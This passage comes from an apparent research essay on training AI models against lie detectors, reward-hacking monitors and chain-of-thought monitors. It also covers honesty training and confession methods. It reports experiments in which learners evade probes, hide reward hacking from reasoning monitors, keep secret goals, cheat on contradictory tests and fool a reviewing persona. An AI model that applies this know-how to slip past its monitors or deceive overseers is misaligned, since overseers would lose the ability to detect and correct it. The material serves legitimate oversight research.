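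They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, which they assumed had been labelled carefully and expensively. Simulated cheap labellers then compared the two replies in each remaining conversation. These labellers preferred lies to the truth unless the probe detected them, scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these scores, a labeller chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

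Finally, Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models on the resulting preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the learner on the fixed pairs of replies. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the learner writes several replies of its own, a reward model predicts how much the labellers would like each one, and training favours the replies it scores higher.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
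|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive replies jumped above 85% once the detector's recall fell below about 70 to 75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the learner trained with DPO picked up how often labellers preferred lies, but had little chance to discover which lies the detector would miss.

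The GRPO models learned to tell lies of a kind the detector missed, rather than to lie indiscriminately. If the detector's recall is *r*, a learner that lies without regard to the detector gets an average reward of 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if *r* is below one third. At 57% recall, indiscriminate lying would get about 0.29, yet the model lied 93% of the time, and almost all its replies scored below the detector's threshold.

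The learner found ways past the detector even though no gradients passed through it. The detector read only the original model's activations, and only while the dataset was being labelled. The learner was then trained on a reward model's predictions of the labellers' choices, so two steps separated it from the detector. This is strong evidence that training can favour behaviour that gets past a detector even when no gradients pass through that detector.

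The strength of a penalty for drifting away from a reference model also mattered. In GRPO, the learner maximises

R − β · D<sub>KL</sub>(π‖π<sub>0</sub>)

where R is the reward, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the learner's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π<sub>0</sub>, and β sets the size of the penalty. With recall around 70%, a small β led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a larger β brought the rate of deception towards zero. With recall around 90%, β made much less difference.

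A small change in the alarm threshold separated these two cases. Allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful replies instead of 0.1% raised recall from about 68% to 91%. A developer who chose the lower false alarm rate to spare expensive labellers unnecessary reviews could therefore get a deceptive outcome instead of an honest one.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector recall above 90%, training on fixed data where possible, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. These conditions are hard to guarantee for a frontier model. Recall was easy to measure in the experiment because a reply counted as a lie only if it contradicted the prompt, but nobody can measure recall on lies that people can't recognise. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use ever weaker penalties for diverging from the reference model. And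 a more powerful reward model generally produced more deception at the same recall, which suggests that better training methods could make the problem worse.

### Penalising flagged actions or filtering them out

A penalty lowers the reward for a flagged action, whereas a filter removes the action from the training data, so the learner is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. Wong, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Steering RL Training*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The learner solved programming problems, but a loophole let it supply its own version of the function that checked its answers. It almost never tried this before training, but after training with no safeguard, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of its attempts on test problems.

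The penalty was the same size as the reward for a correct solution, so it cancelled the reward a flagged hack had earned. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If an honest solution earns 1 and a flagged hack ends up with 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the hack less likely. A filter instead keeps the hack out of the comparison.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty held hacking at about 0% and the filter at 0.9%. The 0.9% is surprising, since the filter kept every hack out of training. The researchers attribute it to answers that solved the problem properly but also replaced the checking function. The filter let these answers through and they earned a reward, so the habit of replacing the function could grow.

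With the probe as a penalty, none of the three runs learned to hack, even though the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. When the researchers reversed some of the perfect monitor's verdicts to make it 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The probe may have reacted to early signs of hacking, as the researchers suggest, or its mistakes may have been less harmful than random ones. With three runs each, chance could also explain the difference. When the probe was used as a filter, one run learned to hack.

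Wong, Engels and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a monitor that read only the learner's code. It caught 85 to 95% of the hacks but raised many false alarms, and its accuracy fell to about 50% during training. It still gave some protection when used as a penalty, but it failed in two of three runs when used as a filter. Both uses harmed the learner's programming ability more than the probe did.

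A false alarm does more harm under a penalty, which pushes the learner away from good work, than under a filter, which only discards the example. At equal accuracy, filtered runs scored about 2.3% higher on programming. But in one run with the probe, the filter came to remove more than half of the answers, and the few hacks that got through then had more influence among those that remained.

In the runs where the learner began to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, while in the other runs it changed little. The researchers saw behaviour that could have been evasion of both the probe and the language model, but they had too few runs to establish that it caused the fall.

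Probes may not be worth using where the hack is visible in the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment, found that the hacks that emerged in such tasks were often lazy and obvious. The learner almost never produced the subtler hacks that would make a probe useful, so training rarely had any to reward.

### A probe as the reward itself

Goodfire has gone further by using probes to supply the main reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to train the open model Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers.

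1. Two probes find individual claims in the answer and estimate which are false.
2. The learner reconsiders each suspect claim, and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Another pair of probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimates whether the learner has dealt with the mistake properly.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the learner according to that estimate, multiplied by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

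The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. During the learner's training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the learner couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 rounds cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check every response.

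The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the learner making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the learner was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and inserted corrections, so much of the benefit came from monitoring the answers rather than training.

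The learner doesn't seem to have gamed its reward in the obvious ways. It still made about 63 factual claims per answer, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. The reward probes worked as well on the trained learner's activations as on the frozen copy's, although Prasad and colleagues compared the two in only one run. They conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier, in this case, than evading the probes, but accept that more training could change this. The final evaluation used the same Gemini procedure as the labels, so it could have missed errors that Gemini and the probes shared, despite the team's manual checks.

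Goodfire's experiment also gave the learner less incentive to deceive than FAR.AI's did. In FAR.AI's, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, while in Goodfire's, a false correction that got past the probe earned no more than a true one. Nanda offers a rule that fits both results. Training usually takes the easiest path to a high score, so an activation reader only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn.

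High accuracy before training isn't enough to meet that condition. In their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a linear probe that identified its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they used the same probe in the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

FAR.AI is nevertheless fairly optimistic about probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is less able to produce a model that evades a probe than one that evades a monitor that reads text. Suppressing a model's existing representations tends to make it less capable, because its abilities depend on them, and late training rarely builds new ones. Training also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs, as the equation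 above implies when no gradients pass through the reader. FAR.AI says its later experiments found surprisingly little optimisation against probes, but it doesn't consider the research advanced enough for developers to rely on lie detectors in training.

### Keeping the reader for audits

The remaining option is to keep the overseer's verdicts out of training and consult them only when the learner is finished. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott uses a calculation to illustrate how this differs from training on the verdicts. In his example, only 10% of the training methods available to a developer produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

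Suppose that 100 of 1,000 finished models are aligned, and that 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass an alignment test. If a developer discards every model that fails and tries again with another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead used the test as a training signal, and the test was easy to circumvent, training would mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned would then stay near 10%.

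Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so this improvement requires the developer to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. Adding a second test that is equally accurate and has unrelated errors would raise the chance to 90%, but the developer would have to train about eleven models on average.

A developer who keeps changing the method until the model passes the audit is also selecting for models that pass. MacDermott accepts this but argues that the selection pressure is far weaker than in training on the verdicts. The difference in scale supports him, because even a training run as small as those on Qwen3-4B uses at least 50,000 scored answers, while this developer uses five or six verdicts.

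His conclusion depends on some of the methods working. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter also pointed out that the methods may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, repeated attempts will only go on until a misaligned model passes by luck, which in the first example would take ten tries on average.

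*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects the sharp division between training and auditing because ordinary training objectives already contain many signals loosely related to alignment. Developers have to choose which signals to train on and which to hold back, and the ones they hold back determine how well they can measure the result.

Developers have a special reason not to train on activations. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing left to check. A clean result could then mean that the learner is good or that its faults no longer show. Satya Benson made a similar criticism of Goodfire's wider plans in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, arguing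 that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

Nanda thinks this treats activations too much as a single thing. A more complex probe, an activation oracle or a probe for another concept might still work after training breaks a linear probe. He thinks a developer who trains against one fixed probe could probably fit a new one afterwards. He worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, because this pushes the learner to become unreadable to every probe of that kind. Nobody knows how much training against one method of reading activations damages the others. One could find out by training against a single method and then testing several that weren't used in training.

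An audit-only rule preserves the value of the audit, but Nanda also doubts that the audit is worth much yet. He writes that there are no lie detectors he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not because someone is watching, may be easier to specify from activations than from behaviour. If so, a ban on training with activations would give up a useful tool to protect an unreliable test.

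The audit-only rule has another drawback for ALBA, whose oversight lemma requires the score to reflect what the learner computed. If the probe for recitation never affects the score, the rewritten masterpiece keeps earning 9 throughout training, and the developer finds out about the recitation only at the end. An audit can still improve the next learner if it leads to the cause, as when the decoder's descriptions led Anthropic to the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues more broadly that developers could use a detector to study which remedies work, and perhaps even train against it, if it is robust enough.

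Training doesn't always make a learner harder to read. Training the observer inside Qwen3.6-27B made the assistant easier to monitor. But that training rewarded correct answers about the assistant, and never rewarded the assistant for looking innocent.

### The same choice about written reasoning

Developers already face this choice with the chain of thought, which is much easier to read than activations. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger models working on programming tasks. It detected reward hacking far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. They then added such a monitor's verdicts to the reward. With a little optimisation, the learner became more capable and better behaved. But according to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the learner's reasoning also changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor, so hacking could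 continue undetected.

A convention has since formed, which Nanda describes as accepting training pressure on behaviour but not on written reasoning. METR noted in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI tries to follow this convention. But a commenter on Nanda's post says that Anthropic originally trained against written reasoning and that OpenAI still does so in a method called deliberative alignment. The commenter fears that laboratories will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks laboratories should first have to show that it doesn't.

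If the grader can't see the reasoning, training doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks good. But training on the answer may still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

No comparable convention covers activations, mainly because few developers have tried to train on them. Nanda expects that few will try for some time, because adding probes to a frontier laboratory's training software would be a nuisance and mistakes there are expensive. A commenter disagreed and estimated that the changes would take "at most a few days".

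## Can the learner be trained to explain itself instead?

An overseer that can't read a learner's activations could ask the learner what it did. Christiano suggested that for each situation x, the learner should produce both an action y and a report z that helps the overseer judge the action. The overseer's score is then B(x, y, z), where the report replaces the raw history. If y is a story, Taylor and colleagues suggested that z could be a list of the works it refers to or copies.

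Training the learner to explain itself looks much easier than reading its activations, because the learner doesn't have to decipher its own internal code. If a remembered novel shaped its story, the same network that remembered the novel writes the report. The overseer gets a title instead of billions of numbers, and can check it by reading the book. But it is hard to give the learner an incentive to name the book, since its story would then get a low score.

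### Rewarding informative reports

Developers could reward useful reports by training the learner to maximise

B(x, y, z) + λ · Info(x, y, z)

where Info measures how much the report tells the overseer about the action, and λ sets how much this counts. The values of B and Info below are invented to show what can go wrong.

| What the learner submits | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
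|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Copied story, source hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copied story, source disclosed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The original story beats the hidden copy only if 0.7 + 0.1λ > 0.9, so λ must be above 2. It beats the disclosed copy only if 0.7 + 0.1λ > 0.2 + λ, so λ must be below about 0.56. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so the learner always does best by copying a book. If λ is below 0.7, it hides the copying, and if λ is above 0.7, it copies in order to have something to disclose.

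The original story scores lower than the copied one because it gives the learner little to report. Giving full marks for any complete report, including a truthful statement that the learner copied nothing, wouldn't fix this. An overseer that can't recognise the copy can't tell whether the statement is truthful, so a plagiarist can make the same statement, get the same marks for its report, and keep its higher score for the story.

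### Separate gradients for the action and the report

Christiano's repair was to keep the two scores apart, so that approval trains the action and informativeness trains the report. With the combined reward, one training step changes the weights in the direction

(B + λ · Info) · ∇log π(y, z | x)

where π(y, z | x) is the probability that the learner produces this action and this report. The separate version is

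B · ∇log π(y | x) + Info · ∇log π(z | x, y)

Now the learner gains nothing by copying a book just to disclose it, because Info doesn't affect the choice of action. It also loses nothing by disclosing, because B doesn't affect the choice of report. When a story is copied, naming the source earns 1 and hiding it earns 0, so the learner learns to name its sources. Once it does, copying earns 0.2 and original work earns 0.7, so it learns to write original stories.

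Christiano doubted that this would work. One weakness is that B still depends on the report, so training still favours actions whose faults the report misses. Suppose the learner has a way of copying that its reports expose only 10% of the time. Copying this way earns 0.2 when exposed and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 0.83, which beats the 0.7 for original work. The learner could acquire this habit even if it made every report as informative as it could.

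The formula also doesn't assign separate parts of the network to the story and the report, so an update meant for the story can change the report. A learner that has acquired a general tendency to please the overseer may also do so in its reports.

Someone also has to measure Info. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment where this is possible. The learner alters data, such as photographs of faces, so that nobody can recover one sensitive fact, such as each person's age, while changing as little else as possible. The learner gets more reward when the overseer fails to predict the fact. It also has an incentive to hide the fact where its own predictor, a separate small network, can still recover it, much like the secret messages in the cat pictures.

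In this experiment, the learner's report is a copy of its predictor. The overseer runs the copy to find out how much the altered data still reveals, so it doesn't have to rely on the learner's claims. The learner controls how honest the report is by choosing how much random noise to add to the copy. Saunders expected the learner to look for ways to hide information that it could read but the overseer couldn't. The experiment is only a proposed design, and it requires the experimenters to know the sensitive fact themselves.

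### What should a report cover?

Taylor and colleagues also ask what kind of report would be open-ended enough. A list of sources exposes plagiarism, but a learner that hides messages in cat pictures could list its sources truthfully without revealing the messages. Developers could add a question about hidden messages, but that wouldn't expose misbehaviour that nobody had thought of.

A free-form account could describe any offence, but it lets the learner decide what to mention. The learner might describe the story's themes and structure accurately but leave out where the plot came from. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. So even a perfect lie detector would pass this account.

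Follow-up questions make omissions harder, but an overseer must already suspect something to ask a specific one. A broad question, such as whether the learner did anything the overseer would object to, works only if the learner judges its conduct as the overseer would. Researchers have recently trained models to be honest about a few kinds of misconduct and tested whether the honesty extends to other kinds.

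### Training models to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the models were rewarded for honest confessions regardless of how well they did the task, and the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

With this arrangement, as with Christiano's separate gradients, the learner is not penalised for admitting a fault in its confession. Developers must still decide whether the confession affects the score for the answer. If it doesn't, a copied story still earns 0.9, and the confession helps only the people who read it afterwards. If it does, training can again favour whatever the confession misses. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using its observer's reports to train the assistant.

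Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler kind of confession. They collected 385 school-level questions and gave each one a right and a wrong answer, making 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the assistant answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

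They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a second goal that it had to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive. Afterwards the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it did, and when it had no such goal, at most 1% of its answers claimed one. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of admissions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

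The model's answers revealed less about what the goal was. Li and colleagues divided each goal into three details and asked four questions in a row. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the original model. Questions about transparency and compliance also exposed many of the hidden goals, but questions about harm worked less well. Li and colleagues think this is partly because some of the goals, such as overpaying for flights, weren't obviously harmful. An overseer who asks only about harm can therefore miss misconduct that the learner would admit in response to a different question.

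The confessions didn't make the model behave better, as it completed its secret goals about as often as before. A monitor that read its transcripts was also no better at catching it. The test was easier than a real audit, because the secret goal was in the model's instructions and the model could repeat it. Confessing meant breaking the instruction to keep the secret, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this disobedience contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause.

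In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model only to admit mistakes that they had written into the conversation, and not to make them. They could then no longer recover any details of its secret goals. This suggests that admitting a fault carries over to new situations mainly when the model would commit that fault itself. Developers who want confessions of plagiarism may therefore need examples in which the learner really plagiarised.

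### Honesty fine-tuning

Honesty fine-tuning uses examples of honest answers from a wider range of situations. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, wrote conversations in which the assistant is instructed to deceive, such as a car-repair assistant told to play down serious faults. In half of the data, the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive goals, and it describes its instructions. In the other half, the assistant has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about, and it admits this when asked.

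Wang and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of dishonesty without labelled examples from them. Some tests put an ordinary version of Claude under pressure to lie, and others used models trained to keep a secret. On average, training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated data, such as computer code, helped much less, so the models weren't merely forgetting how to lie.

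Honesty fine-tuning helped least on the question closest to an auditor's concern, which is whether a model will reveal its motive. The model that exploits supposed biases in reward models, which Anthropic also used to test its autoencoders, revealed its motive 36% of the time after the fine-tuning, compared with 10% with prompts alone. The researchers aren't sure how well the model understands its own goals, so they don't know how high this rate could go. Cooney and colleagues found that a similar doubt applies to many models trained to lie.

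Censored models avoid part of this problem because nobody built them for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but were occasionally correct, which suggests they had the knowledge. Honesty training on unrelated subjects was among the most reliable methods for making them more truthful, though no method eliminated false answers.

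The censored models were also good at identifying their own false answers when the researchers asked them to classify the text, doing nearly as well as an uncensored model. This shows that a model can recognise a false statement it has just made, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since any model with information about the history could do the same.

More capable models won't necessarily be more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

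### An honest persona with its own weights

Training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for its ordinary work. Dietz and colleagues avoid this by putting an "honest persona" in a small set of additional weights, which stay off while the model answers. Afterwards the software turns them on and inserts an instruction to review the answer. The persona writes a review that ends with PASS or FAIL. The software then removes the review from the conversation, so the model never receives it as input.

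The researchers worried that the persona would learn to say what an outside reader would say, like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, so they had a stronger model write the training reviews using information such a reader would lack. The stronger model was given a model's answers under neutral instructions and under instructions that encouraged a fault, such as flattering the user, and was given which instructions produced each answer. They tried to keep only cases where the answering model had actually misbehaved and the fault wasn't obvious from the answer.

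They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with the same planted motive as the model that exploits reward-model biases.

| Reviewer | Answers exploiting a bias that it flagged | Clean answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The misaligned model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The misaligned model, with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

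Ordinary Llama flagged nearly half of the faults without any training as a reviewer, although Dietz and colleagues describe them as invisible from outside. A version of Llama trained on the same reviews would have been a fairer comparison. The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge, because they often named the bias the model had exploited and sometimes the fictional study it came from.

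This knowledge may have come from the weights rather than the computation behind a particular answer. When the researchers turned the persona on in an empty conversation, with no answer to review, it often listed the biases it had learned to exploit. An auditor can use such a list, but a learner whose weights encode that it sometimes copies might report copying every story.

In another version, the additional weights stayed off until the review began, so the persona used the same activations that had produced the answer. It was 85% to 87% accurate overall, compared with 96% when the additional weights also reprocessed the answer, so access to the original computation wasn't what made the persona accurate. The researchers suggest that the persona may need to process the answer itself to make signs of misconduct easier to find, but they trained each version only once.

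Tests of the persona with Qwen3-14B also give some evidence on Taylor and colleagues' unforeseen third offence. The persona was right 93.9% of the time about kinds of misconduct it had trained on and 90.6% about kinds left out of its training. Linear probes scored 88.2% and 81.0%, respectively. However, the persona did very badly at recognising made-up statistics unless it had trained on them.

A persona that reads the conversation can also be manipulated by it. An automated tester looked for prompts that would make the model write something harmful and the persona approve it. When it targeted the persona directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence about such manipulation to the review instruction protected a Qwen model for 50 attempts but didn't protect a Gemma model.

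### Sincere reports that are wrong

Dietz and colleagues suggest that made-up statistics may be hard to confess because a model can invent a figure without representing it as false. This illustrates the main objection to self-reports, which is that honesty training can make a learner say what it believes, but the learner may be wrong about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests that this is partly because ordinary training rewards models for accurate statements about the world but not about themselves. A learner that relies on remembered passages without registering this could sincerely report that its story is original.

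A model can also confess to something it didn't do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model whose teacher had no planted flaw. Asked about its goals, the control gave a detailed, sinister answer about maximising user engagement and collecting data. The details mostly followed the wording of the question. Among 14 models with planted flaws, how often they confessed varied greatly with the flaw and the question.

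Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model continue conversations in the role of the user, and it often said that the solution was wrong. It did this after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. If half of the solutions were wrong, only about two thirds of these claims would be right.

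False confessions do limited damage when they name something an overseer can check. If the learner claims to have copied a novel, the overseer can compare that novel with what the learner wrote. A false confession about a motive is much harder to dismiss, and an overseer that penalises it would punish good work.

Training a learner to report the truth can make it less honest if it believes something else. Li and colleagues chose very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, so it presumably believed that answer. When they trained it to call its answer false and the real answer true, it mostly stopped admitting hidden goals in later tests. When they instead trained it to defend its mistaken answer, much of its tendency to admit them returned. The training seems to teach a model to report what it believes, so developers need examples where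 they know what the model believes. Li and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to pursue a goal from examples of behaviour without being able to state the goal.

However, a learner may know what it did and still not report it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied agents whose tests contradicted their specification. In 454 of the 467 episodes where an agent cheated, the agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning, and in about a third it called its approach a hack or something similar. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models. When cheating is deliberate like this, the learner may lack only the willingness to report it, though an overseer that can see the reasoning may not need the report.

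The same study suggests that a model can be forthcoming under the same pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them. But they were reporting a fault in the task, which is easier than admitting a fault of their own.

Developers can also check the learner's reports against what it does and reward the accurate ones. Training the observer inside Qwen3.6-27B this way made it outperform honesty fine-tuning on average. This works for questions that an experiment can settle, such as whether the learner would have given a different verdict without the user's opinion. For plagiarism, developers could train the learner on books they had chosen, have it write stories that draw on them, and reward it for naming the right book. They would then have to rely on its unchecked reports about all the other books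 it had read.

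## Can the learner be made to compute in a form an overseer can read?

A learner's report is separate from the work it describes, so a learner can copy a novel and leave the copying out of its report. Christiano's other replacement for the raw history was to change how the learner computes so that the record itself is readable. He wrote of an "understandable model class", a family of models whose intermediate steps people can follow. Training would look for the best performer within that family, and the overseer could read *C* without a probe or decoder.

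He had limited hope that attention and external memory would provide such a record. A model with attention gives each stored item a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight on item *i* is

w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

If three documents have scores of 4, 1 and 1, their weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. An overseer can see from these weights that the model drew almost entirely on the first document, and can then read it.

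The weights show which document the model consulted but not what it did with the contents, because that processing happens in ordinary layers. They also become harder to interpret deeper in the network. After one round of attention, the numbers stored for the second document may already include information from the first, so a high weight on the second document in a later layer could mean that the model is using information from either. Like a log of database queries, the weights also don't reveal a novel that the learner memorised in training.

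### When reasoning has to pass through text

Chain of thought is external memory written in words. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back, and continues from there. Whether this gives the overseer a record of the computation depends on whether the model needs to write the result down.

In a standard language model, information moves only upwards through the layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing in the last layer can return to the first except as a written token. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it has to write something. If a model has 80 layers and each step of a calculation takes at least two, it can do at most 40 steps in one pass. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, would take at least 25 passes, and the model would have to write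 intermediate results into the text between passes.

If a task fits into one forward pass, the model can complete it without writing out any intermediate steps. A longer calculation forces the model to write something, but the architecture doesn't require the tokens to mean what they normally mean in English.

Anthropic traced which internal features of a Claude model influenced which others, and compared the traces with the model's written reasoning. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of that work, describes three arithmetic cases. On a simple problem, the written steps matched the trace. On a harder problem, the prompt suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The model's written steps justified that answer, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from it. Without the suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace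 showed that it had guessed.

Newer models can do more reasoning in a single pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models solved competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take a person 3.6 minutes half the time, and Astra had the same success rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. But OpenAI also found that with reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to reason in the output.

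### Faithful text and useful text

An overseer who relies on the chain of thought assumes that the text is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation behind the answer, and that the behaviour is monitorable, meaning a particular reader can detect it from the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for either assumption doesn't establish the other, and give a case study in each direction.

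In one study, open reasoning models analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to detect whether the reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well. To test whether the model used this information, they removed the component of the activations that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. This suggests that the model was using the information, though the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

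Li and colleagues then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched the human label 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

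One analysis the jury accepted was of a program that joins two copies of a string. According to the model's analysis, a null character inside the string would make the program reserve too little memory. But the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character. If there are *n* characters before it, two copies and a final null take up 2*n* + 1 bytes, which is exactly what the program reserves. The jury had enough information to find this mistake, but apparently accepted the analysis because it was coherent. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task wasn't hopeless.

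The jury had to judge difficult technical work, though, which is harder than noticing that a learner has written about cheating. The study shows that a reader can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, but it gives little evidence of how often a good monitor would miss open misconduct.

In the other study, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer to a factual question. The model switched to that wrong answer on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor then correctly classified all 22 selected cases, in half of which the model had switched. But the monitor also had the correct answer, and a rule that checked only the model's final answer would have done equally well, so the monitor's success gives no evidence about the reasoning.

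The researchers also looked for the place in the network where the expert's supposed opinion took effect. They copied activations from a run without the claim into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

R = (m<sub>patched</sub> − m<sub>hinted</sub>) / (m<sub>clean</sub> − m<sub>hinted</sub>)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the suggested one. If m is 4 without the claim, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, R is 3/6, or 0.5. Seven such tests found no compact site that controlled the effect. About 73% of the selected chains of thought mentioned the expert, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these mentions reflected how the claim had influenced the answer.

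The oversight lemma requires some of both properties. The text has to contain whatever the learner computed that is relevant to the value of its action, and the overseer has to recognise the importance of that information. The text doesn't have to be faithful in every detail. If a learner writes "I'll rework the plot of that old novel", the overseer can give the story a low score even if the text misdescribes how the learner chose the novel.

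Neither property helps with harm that the learner never considered. A learner might propose a factory design that would poison a river, yet have computed nothing about the river. Its reasoning could still be complete and honest. The lemma allows for this, but someone still has to work out what the factory would do.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model do a task and another answer a question about what it did. Some questions ask whether a hint affected the answer, and others ask which steps the model took or whether it cheated. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches (TPR) with the share of negative cases it clears (TNR):

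g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

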